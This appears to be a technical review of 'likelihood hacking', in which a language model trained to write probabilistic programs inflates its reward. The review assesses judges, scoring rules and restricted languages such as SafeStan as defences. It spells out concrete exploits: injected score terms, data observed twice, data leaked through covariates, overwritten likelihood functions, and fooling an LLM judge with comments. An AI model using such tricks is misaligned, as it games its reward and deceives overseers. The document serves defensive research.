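ModelSMC also offers a less noisy estimate, which draws θ from an approximate posterior instead of the prior. The correct weight for each draw is the prior density divided by the posterior density, but the formula in the appendix inverts this ratio. Implementing it as written reverses the Occam factor. If the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior, the estimate will be about 100 times too high, and widening the prior will raise the reward.

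### Comparing programs in pairs

Mishra-Sharma's own method never estimates the density of the data under a single program. A language model writes simulators along with their priors, and for each pair of programs a neural network learns to tell their simulations apart. If f(x) is the network's output for dataset x, training minimises the average of exp(f/2) on simulations from program i and exp(−f/2) on simulations from program j. At each x, the best output satisfies

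Zᵢ(x) exp(f/2) = Zⱼ(x) exp(−f/2), so f(x) = log Zⱼ(x) − log Zᵢ(x)

The network's output on the real data therefore estimates the difference in log marginal likelihood. When observations share parameters, Mishra-Sharma trains the network on whole sets of them, which avoids the product error.

These scores are only relative, which is enough for GRPO because it needs only differences within a group. But each network has its own errors, so the pairwise results may be inconsistent, with program A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Mishra-Sharma therefore fits a set of log marginal likelihoods to all the pairwise results by least squares and uses the remaining disagreement as a warning. Averaging each program's margins over its rivals instead would exaggerate the differences by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K programs, or 14% for the eight programs per round used in most of the experiments.

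The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle. Eight programs need 28 comparisons, but a GRPO group of 160 needs 12,720, and the experiments trained five networks per comparison. Comparing every program with one fixed reference would take 160 comparisons, but the estimates would be poor for programs very different from the reference, because a network learns little about the odds once it can perfectly separate the simulations.

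The method has been tested only on simulated data, where the truth was known, and it worked moderately well. It picked the right family of models for eight of ten standard epidemics and nine of ten epidemics of a disease without immunity, but only five of ten in which infected people went through a delay before becoming infectious. The delay barely changes the epidemic curve, and the method picked the simpler family in the other five. Used as a reward, such a score would train the language model to leave out delays, whether because ten noisy observations can't support them or because the networks failed to detect them. On real data unlike what either program simulates, a network's output is an extrapolation, and no theorem establishes how accurate it is.

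### Scoring rules that need only samples

A third approach drops the marginal likelihood and measures the distance between simulations and data. The energy score does this without fitting a network. For a single measurement y it is

average of |Y − y| − ½ × average of |Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are independent simulations and lower is better. Because it is a proper scoring rule, no program can beat the true distribution on average, and we can estimate both terms from samples without bias.

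The second term is essential because rewarding a small average error |Y − y| alone would train the language model to remove all randomness from its programs. Suppose the data are standard normal. A program that simulates standard normal values has an average error of 1.13, while a program that always returns zero has an average error of 0.80. With the second term, the simulating program scores 0.56 and the constant one still scores 0.80.

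A program can still cheat if its simulations aren't independent. If every second simulation is the negative of the one before, each still looks standard normal, but neighbouring values are further apart, and a score computed from these pairs improves to 0.33. The evaluator should run each simulation in a fresh process with its own random seed.

With such a rule, the reward no longer measures the marginal likelihood. Fong and Holmes showed that only the log-probability gives a total that doesn't depend on how we group the data. Energy scores also barely penalise errors on rare events, which hardly affect an average distance. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* criticises search systems that select programs by general-purpose distances, because those distances weren't derived from a posterior over models. But its own comparison is inconclusive. Replacing the likelihood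 weights with mean squared error worsened the median result from 256 to 265 nats, but the 90% interval for the replacement ran from 251 to 342, which includes the original median.

### A language model as judge

Unlike these checks, the GPT-5.2 judge mentioned earlier reads the code. Karwowski and colleagues used it as a safeguard during a separate training run of 12 steps. It read 9,203 programs and labelled five as likelihood hacking and the rest as honest. Three of the five were labelled with a confidence of at least 0.8 and received a penalty of −100 nats, while the other two kept their rewards.

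One of the three penalised programs contained this line:

```python
pm.Potential('data_structure', pm.math.log(1 + pm.math.exp(-d * n)))
```

The judge was right that the term doesn't belong there. But `d` was 3 in the coin task, so if `n` is a count of at least 1, the term adds less than 0.05 nats, and the program would have passed the check that sums over the eight sequences. The judge penalised the program for using that type of construction, by an amount unrelated to what the program gained.

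The judge flagged only five of 9,203 programs. In the coin runs without safeguards, the exact test flagged 1.1% of the programs sampled, and at that rate the judge should have found about 100. There may have been fewer to find, since the exact test flagged none of 420 programs sampled under the judge. But with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or about 65 programs in 9,203, so the judge may have missed most of them. Three penalties can't plausibly have removed such programs from the whole run. To measure the judge's error rate, we would have to run the exact test on the same programs the judge labelled, including many it called honest.

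A judge can read a 100-flip program, which has too many possible outcomes to enumerate, as easily as a three-flip one. But a judge is also the check that a language model could most easily learn to fool, because a program's names and comments influence the judge and have no effect on M.

### Penalise, discard or correct

A flagged program can receive a low reward or be left out of the update. Suppose an honest program earns −2 nats, a hack earns the maximum of +20, and the check catches a fraction p of hacks. If each caught hack receives −100 instead, the average reward for hacking is 20 − 120p, which falls below the honest program's −2 once p exceeds about 18%. If we discard the hacks we catch, the remaining ones still earn +20, so at any detection rate below 100% training still favors hacking, though the program-writing model learns it more slowly.

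Large penalties also cause problems. In a group of 160 programs that otherwise average −2 nats, one penalty of −100 raises the advantage of every other program, including undetected hacks, by 0.6 nats. That is over four times the average difference between the honest coin models. False alarms do more harm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of hierarchical models, their average reward falls by about one nat, and the language model may learn to avoid them.

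It makes sense, then, to penalise programs that a calculation proves invalid, such as those with a positive reward on coin flips, and to discard programs that a judge only suspects. The loop should remove a discarded program before it computes the group average. If it only sets the program's advantage to zero, the program's reward stays in the average, and a reward of +20 lowers every other advantage by 0.14 nats.

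When we can compute M, we can instead correct the reward by using log Z(y) − log M, the score the program would get if we normalised it. This removes the constant of 9.21. The program that copies the flips and the one with the "regularisation" term both drop to −2.08 nats, the score of a fair coin, and the correction restores the mass lost by the program that observed its data twice. Raising M alone no longer increases the reward, and we don't have to choose a penalty size. But the correction fails if M is infinite, and we have to compute M for every program the language model writes, which for three flips means eight SMC runs per program instead of one.

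## Restricting the modelling language so that the reward stays valid

We can restrict the language model to a modelling language in which it can't write an unnormalised program, so we don't have to compute the total data mass M for every program. Karwowski and colleagues designed such a language, L_safe, and proved that M = 1 for every program it accepts. They also built checkers that apply similar rules to PyMC and Stan. The proof covers a small idealised language, and the evidence that the checkers help during training is weak.

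### What the safe language forbids

L_safe treats the modelled data differently from every other quantity in a program. It has three rules:

1. A program must observe each data point exactly once. It can't use a data point before observing it, and it can't observe anything else, such as a constant.
2. A program can't contain score terms.
3. A program can sample and observe only with proper distributions, whose total mass is 1. The language has no operator for adding two densities.

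A checker can enforce these rules by reading the code, without running any inference. Applied to the programs from earlier sections, they give these results:

| What the program does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Adds a constant 9.21 | No score terms |
| Adds a term named "regularisation" | No score terms |
| Adds squared residuals to `target` | No score terms |
| Adds two copies of each flip's distribution | Proper distributions only |
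| Puts a flat prior on the log-odds | Proper distributions only |
| Observes the flips twice | Observe each data point once |
| Sets each flip's bias to the flip itself | Observe each data point once |
| Never observes the flips | Observe each data point once |
| Observes a constant under a narrow Gaussian | Observe each data point once |
| Hard-codes the flips it saw in the prompt | None |

Once a program has observed a data point, it can use the value to set later probabilities without making the reward invalid. For example, a program with no unknown quantities might set the chance of heads on the next flip to (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). For heads, heads, tails, its predictions are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. The uniform-prior coin gives the same probability for this sequence and for each of the other seven, so the total is 1. The program that used the share of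 heads in all three flips to predict those same flips had a total of 2.89.

Ordinary regression also remains possible. The program draws a slope, then observes each response under a Gaussian centred on the slope times the covariate. The covariate isn't modelled, so the program can read it at any time. If the covariate is a noisy measurement that we want to model, the program first observes it under its own distribution, then uses the observed value to predict the response.

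The weights in a mixture must add up to 1, and L_safe has an operator that guarantees this. A program can also build a mixture with a conditional. In an example from Karwowski and colleagues, the program tosses a fair coin, then observes y under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 or 10 depending on the result. Z(y) is then the average of the two Gaussian densities at y.

Both branches of a conditional must observe the same data. Suppose each branch is taken with probability ½, and one observes a real coin flip as fair while the other observes nothing. Heads and tails would each get ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, so M would be 1.5.

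### Why every accepted program has M = 1

By the theorem, integrating Z(y) over all possible data gives exactly 1 for any accepted program and any values of its other inputs. The proof is by induction. The simplest programs have M = 1, and every permitted way of combining such programs gives another program with M = 1.

A program that only returns a value or draws a sample uses no data, so its Z is the total mass of a proper distribution, which is 1. If a program only observes y under a distribution D, Z(y) is the density of D at y. D can't depend on y, because the program can't access y before observing it, so Z(y) also integrates to 1 over y.

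The main step concerns programs that run one part after another. The first part observes data y₁ and passes a result v to the second part, which observes separate data y₂. Write μ(v; y₁) for the weight that the first part gives to the result v. Integrating this weight over v gives the first part's marginal likelihood, Z₁(y₁). The marginal likelihood of the whole program is

Z(y₁, y₂) = ∫ μ(v; y₁) Z₂(y₂; v) dv

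To get M, we integrate over both sets of data and then change the order of integration, so that the integral over y₂ comes first:

M = ∫∫ [∫ μ(v; y₁) Z₂(y₂; v) dv] dy₂ dy₁

= ∫∫ μ(v; y₁) [∫ Z₂(y₂; v) dy₂] dv dy₁

= ∫∫ μ(v; y₁) dv dy₁

= ∫ Z₁(y₁) dy₁ = 1

The bracket in the second line equals 1 for every v, because we have already shown that the second part is normalised for every input. The last line follows because the first part is also normalised.

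For the uniform-prior coin, the first part draws a bias θ and observes nothing, and the second part observes three flips. For any fixed θ, the likelihoods of the eight possible sequences sum to 1. Averaging over θ preserves this sum, so the marginal likelihoods also sum to 1, and we can show this without calculating any of them.

The forbidden constructs break the step where the bracket becomes 1. If a program sets the bias to the flip, v changes with y₂, so we can't hold it fixed while integrating over y₂. If a program observes y₂ twice, the bracket contains a squared density. If a program adds a score term of 5 nats, the bracket becomes e⁵ instead of 1.

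In a conditional, the condition gives weights w₁ and w₂ to the two branches and may involve its own data. Each branch has M = 1 over the same remaining data, so integrating over those data leaves w₁ + w₂. This sum is the marginal likelihood of the condition, which also integrates to 1.

Tonelli's theorem lets us change the order of integration because none of the quantities is negative. The textbook version requires each space to be divisible into countably many regions of finite mass, which isn't always possible for the weights that a program produces. Karwowski and colleagues therefore use a more general version that Staton proved in 2017. They also replace impossible parameters with valid ones, so that every Gaussian or Bernoulli in the language is proper. For example, a negative standard deviation becomes 1, as does a probability above 1.

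### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers the exact integral, but the reward is an estimate of it. L_safe would still accept the narrow prior centred on a quadrature grid point, which gained 3.7 nats earlier, because it is a valid distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover overflow either. The language has no recursion, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that adding it might make the rules impossible for a computer to check in every case.

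Memorised data also remain a problem, as the last row of the table shows, because the theorem applies to a fixed program as the data vary.

Data can also leak through a program's other inputs. Suppose that the evaluator supplies the flips twice, once as modelled data and once as an ordinary covariate:

```stan
data {
  array[3] int<lower=0, upper=1> y;
  vector<lower=0, upper=1>[3] y_copy;
}
model {
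  y ~ bernoulli(y_copy);
}
```

This program observes `y` once, under a proper distribution, and its eight probabilities sum to 1 for any fixed `y_copy`. But if `y_copy` always equals `y`, the program scores 0 nats on every dataset. The evaluator must therefore ensure that no covariate reveals the data, either as a full copy or as a summary such as their mean.

A normalised program can even receive an infinite reward. Suppose it draws a standard deviation from the positive half of a normal distribution, then observes y under a Gaussian centred on zero with that standard deviation. At y = 0 the Gaussian's height is proportional to one over the standard deviation, and its average over the prior is infinite. The density still integrates to 1, because it is finite everywhere else. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge such infinities but say they are not a problem, because the datasets that cause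 them have total measure zero. Real records can still contain these values. If a program draws a new standard deviation for each day of rainfall, a single dry day makes its reward infinite. Scoring rounded measurements as probabilities instead of densities would fix this.

### SafePyMC

PyMC programs are Python code, which is much harder to restrict than L_safe. SafePyMC therefore inspects the model after the code has built it and before inference begins. It rejects a model that contains a `pm.Potential`, uses a custom density function, or does not attach its observations to the supplied data.

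Karwowski and colleagues tested SafePyMC on 20 exploits chosen from the highest-reward programs, along with one honest coin model. It rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the honest model. They then applied it to 37,339 working programs from all their training runs. It processed every one without failing and rejected all 116 that had earned a positive reward.

This test is less demanding than it sounds. Nearly all the known high-reward exploits relied on `pm.Potential`, so a checker that bans it was bound to catch them. The test also included only one honest program, which is too few to estimate how often the checker rejects good models. In the two main coin runs, 1,410 working programs contained a score term, about 13 times as many as had a positive reward. SafePyMC would reject all 1,410, including any whose score term was harmless or correctly normalised.

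The three conditions don't rule out a program that sets each flip's bias to the flip itself. It has no score term and attaches its observation to the real data. The generated code can also read the data before it builds the model, and then the model contains only the resulting numbers. A checker that inspects the finished model can't determine whether those numbers came from the data or from the program's author. An evaluator could build the model on two different datasets of the same size and reject it if anything besides the observed values changed.

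Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that SafePyMC can't be made complete, because Python code can alter almost any object while it runs. For example, a generated program could replace the function that computes the model's log-likelihood with a version that returns 20 nats more. Running the checker in a separate process would protect the checker, but the altered function would still run during inference unless the evaluator rebuilt the model from a trusted description.

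### SafeStan

Stan programs can't alter the software that runs them in this way, so a checker can verify more about them from their source code. SafeStan is a prototype that adds L_safe's rules to the Stan compiler. The evaluator names the variables that the program is supposed to model. SafeStan requires each of these protected variables to appear exactly once on the left of a `~` statement, with one of Stan's built-in distributions, and forbids earlier code from reading it. A program can use its other inputs freely but can't observe them.

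Besides `target +=`, SafeStan bans several less obvious ways of changing the score. One is `reject()`, which discards chosen parameter values. If the coin model with a uniform prior rejects every bias below one half, its total mass falls to 1/2. SafeStan also requires exactly one explicit prior for each parameter, stated before the program uses that parameter. This rule excludes the flat priors that Stan supplies by default.

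Some restrictions exist mainly to make the code easier to check. For example, a program can't put an observation inside a loop, because the checker would then have to work out how many times the loop runs. The programmer has to observe all the flips in a single statement instead.

According to Karwowski and colleagues, every program that passes SafeStan's checks corresponds to a normalised model. But the published list of SafeStan's restrictions doesn't cover the error that Domke noticed, in which Stan keeps half of a normal prior without rescaling it. Unless the implementation corrects for this, such a program would pass with M = 1/2, so it's worth testing this case before relying on the claim.

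### Training with the checks switched on

Karwowski and colleagues used a SafeStan-style gate in one coin run of 12 steps and 4,800 programs. The language model still wrote PyMC, so the system first tried to translate each program into Stan. It discarded the 5.2% that it couldn't translate, then penalised eight of the remaining programs.

Those eight penalties are weak evidence about how well SafeStan works. Words in comments triggered five of them, and the full compiler check was switched off, so the gate relied on simpler heuristics. An earlier version of the paper was more favourable, reporting that seven programs contained score-injection patterns and that the SafeStan compiler caught an eighth that the heuristics had missed. If 1.1% of the translated programs were unnormalised, as in the runs without safeguards, the gate should have found about 50. Either this run produced far fewer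 unnormalised programs, translation removed many of them, or the gate missed most of them.

The main evidence that gates reduce hacking comes from audits that summed the marginal likelihood over all eight sequences:

| Runs | Programs audited | Unnormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs without a gate | 961 | 11 |
| One run with the GPT-5.2 judge | 420 | 0 |
| One or more runs with a SafeStan-style gate | 218 | 0 |

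The three gated runs together had no unnormalised programs among the 638 sampled. If gates made no difference and the sampled programs were independent, all 11 unnormalised programs would fall in the ungated group only about 0.4% of the time. So the difference is unlikely to be due to which programs happened to be audited.

But the runs differed in more than whether a gate was on. The SafeStan-style run, for example, produced 400 programs per step, while the main coin runs produced 800. Programs from the same run also come from closely related versions of one language model, so a few runs with unusual random seeds could explain the whole difference. Most of the gated programs came from the judge's run. The audit of the SafeStan-style gate alone would find nothing about 8% of the time even if 1.1% of programs were unnormalised.

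A better experiment would start pairs of runs from the same model, prompts and random seeds, switch on the gate in one run of each pair, and audit equal numbers of programs from both. Even if the programs were independent, detecting a halving of the 1.1% rate with 80% power would take about 4,200 audited programs from each group. The audit should also look separately at the programs the gate let through and at everything the language model wrote, because a gate can filter out hacks very well without teaching the language model to stop producing them.

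The claims about SafeStan have become more modest to match this evidence. In the conference proceedings abstract, Karwowski and colleagues wrote that SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In the latest version, they claim only that their checkers "rejected every discovered exploit family". The later claim concerns how the checkers handle known programs and doesn't depend on what happens during training.

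### How many existing models fit the rules

To estimate what modellers lose under the restrictions, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from textbooks, tutorials, conference talks and public databases. They asked a language model to rewrite each one for SafeStan without changing its meaning, then ran each original and its translation and compared the results.

SafeStan accepted 315 models unchanged, and another 406 needed only minor changes, such as reordering statements or replacing a loop. These 721 models are 62% of the total. An earlier check found that eight of ten randomly chosen models were compatible, but with so small a sample, the true share could have been anywhere from 44% to 97%.

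The overall figure depends heavily on where the models come from. Michael Betancourt wrote 302 of them, and 88% of those fit. Of the other 861, 53% fit. For PosteriorDB, a collection used to test inference software, the figure is 49%.

Some of the minor changes would also be unavailable in a training loop. In one example from the translating model's instructions, the original program computes the mean of the data before observing them. SafeStan forbids this, so the translation supplies a second copy of the data as an ordinary input and takes the mean of that. This is harmless in the example because the program never uses the mean in its model. But the same arrangement let `y_copy` score 0 nats on every dataset, and an evaluator who fixes the data interface in advance wouldn't allow it. The published totals don't separate such translations from the rest.

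The remaining 442 models needed larger changes, for these main reasons:

| Obstacle | Models |
|---|---|
| Flat or improper prior | 164 |
| Likelihood that would need its own built-in function | 109 |
| Data interface that would need rewriting | 50 |
| Custom prior or random process | 43 |
| Finite mixture | 40 |

Karwowski and colleagues propose replacing the flat priors with wide proper ones and adding a mixture operator to SafeStan. These two fixes would bring in another 204 models, for a projected total of 925, or 79.5%. The mixture operator is uncontroversial, since L_safe already has one. But replacing a flat prior requires choosing the new prior's width, and the reward depends on that choice even when the posterior hardly does.

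An older survey shows how common these habits are. Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2021), in *Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming*, wanted to translate Stan programs into languages that describe how data arise step by step. They examined 531 of Stan's official example models for features that make this difficult:

| Feature | Share of models |
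|---|---|
| A parameter has no explicit prior | 58% |
| An expression, such as a sum of parameters, stands on the left of `~` | 15% |
| The program gives a distribution to the same parameter more than once | 8% |

SafeStan rejects all three as written. The translating model could still adapt 53% of a similar set of official examples, partly because a missing prior is often easy to supply. For example, if a parameter must lie between 0 and 1, an explicit uniform prior has density 1 over that range, so adding it does not change the model.

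Giving a parameter two priors has a less obvious effect on the reward. The program multiplies the two densities and doesn't normalise the product. The product of two standard normal priors integrates to 0.28, which lowers log M by 1.27 nats. If both priors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the product integrates to 2.8 and log M rises by 1.04 nats. Baudart and colleagues assume that whoever wrote these examples used such features on purpose, and comments in the code support this. A statistician who wants only the posterior has no reason to avoid them.

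### Is the cost worth paying?

The rules forbid some constructs with legitimate uses, such as score terms that encode expert knowledge. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions would be unnecessarily strict for a trusted modeller, but argue that a language model under optimisation pressure isn't one, and that any exception could become a new way to inflate the reward.

The reply is convincing for unrestricted score terms, since a checker can't tell a missing normalising constant from a bonus by reading the term. It is less convincing for the 109 models whose likelihoods have no built-in function. Many of these, such as hidden Markov models and survival models with incomplete records, are normalised. If the language can't express them, training will favour the best model it can express, and the reward won't show that a better one was unavailable.

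The theorem allows L_safe to include any additional operation that turns proper distributions into proper distributions, which could reduce this drawback. An expert could write a hidden Markov likelihood once, prove that it is normalised, and add it to the language as a built-in function that programs could use but not change. Some models wouldn't need such a function in L_safe itself, because L_safe, unlike Stan, can draw discrete unknowns. For a hidden Markov model, a program can draw each hidden state and then observe the data point that depends on it.

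For small discrete datasets, the restrictions may not be worth imposing. With three flips, for example, an evaluator can compute M by summing over all eight sequences, so it can accept any program and subtract log M from its reward. The safe language is more useful on larger or continuous datasets, where nobody can compute M reliably.

### RefineStat's constraints solve a different problem

*RefineStat* also restricts the programs a language model can write, but it does so to correct accidental errors. It checks each statement as the language model generates it. The statement must parse, call a distribution that exists, use valid parameter names, refer only to variables already defined, and supply values of the right type and range. For example, if the language model writes `sd` where PyMC expects `sigma`, the system resamples the faulty part instead of discarding the whole program.

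RefineStat then fits the completed program and applies seven diagnostics. Most test whether the MCMC sampler worked, for instance by checking that separate chains agree. The others test whether the estimate of predictive accuracy is reliable. A program must pass at least five. If it fails, the system rewrites the likelihood first and the priors later. It chooses the passing program with the best leave-one-out predictive score, so it never uses the marginal likelihood.

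These checks would not prevent likelihood hacking. Adding a constant to the score affects neither the sampler nor the leave-one-out score. A program that uses each observed flip as the probability for that flip would get a leave-one-out score of 0 nats, the maximum for discrete data. To pass the sampler checks, it could include one irrelevant parameter with a normal prior, which the sampler would explore easily.

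L_safe accepts some programs that RefineStat is meant to improve. For example, a common mistake is to give PyMC a variance where it requires a standard deviation. The resulting distribution has the wrong width but is still proper, so M = 1. Inference may also work poorly on a program that L_safe accepts, making the estimate of log Z unreliable. A training system could use both sets of checks. It could also use RefineStat's method of resampling faulty statements to replace a forbidden score term while the language model is still writing the program. This would preserve the rest of the program and avoid the need to choose a penalty.

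### Languages with exact inference

A stricter language can remove the estimation error as well. Karwowski and colleagues compare their rules to those of probabilistic circuits, which build a complicated distribution from simple ones by multiplying and mixing. The distributions multiplied together must describe separate variables, much as consecutive parts of an L_safe program must observe separate data, and those mixed together must describe the same variables, like the two branches of a conditional. If the basic distributions are proper and the mixing weights add up to 1, the circuit has M = 1, and a computer can calculate the probability of any dataset exactly in a single pass.

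SPPL, a language that Feras Saad, Martin Rinard and Vikash Mansinghka introduced in 2021, translates programs into expressions of this kind. A reward computed this way has rounding error but no sampling noise, so the language model can't gain from an estimator's errors or lose reward because a posterior is hard to explore. The computation also has no particles, tempering steps or integration grids for the model to exploit.

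SPPL also lets the evaluator handle the data instead of the program. In PyMC and Stan, the program attaches the data to its distributions, so it can observe them twice or read them too early. An SPPL program can define a distribution over named variables, and the evaluator then queries the probability that those variables take the observed values. The scoring data can therefore be kept out of the program, which prevents it from copying them while it runs.

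The restriction narrows the choice of models. SPPL doesn't allow unbounded loops or arbitrary continuous priors on the parameters of other distributions, so it can't express the uniform-prior coin. A program can approximate it with ten equally likely biases, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. Three heads then have a probability of 0.24875 instead of 0.25, a difference of 0.005 nats, and the probabilities of the eight sequences still sum to exactly 1. This approximation is good with one unknown, but a model with ten unknowns and ten values for each has ten billion combinations. Unless the model's structure lets the software treat the unknowns separately, exact calculation is impractical, and the evaluator has to go back to a more general language and an estimated marginal likelihood.
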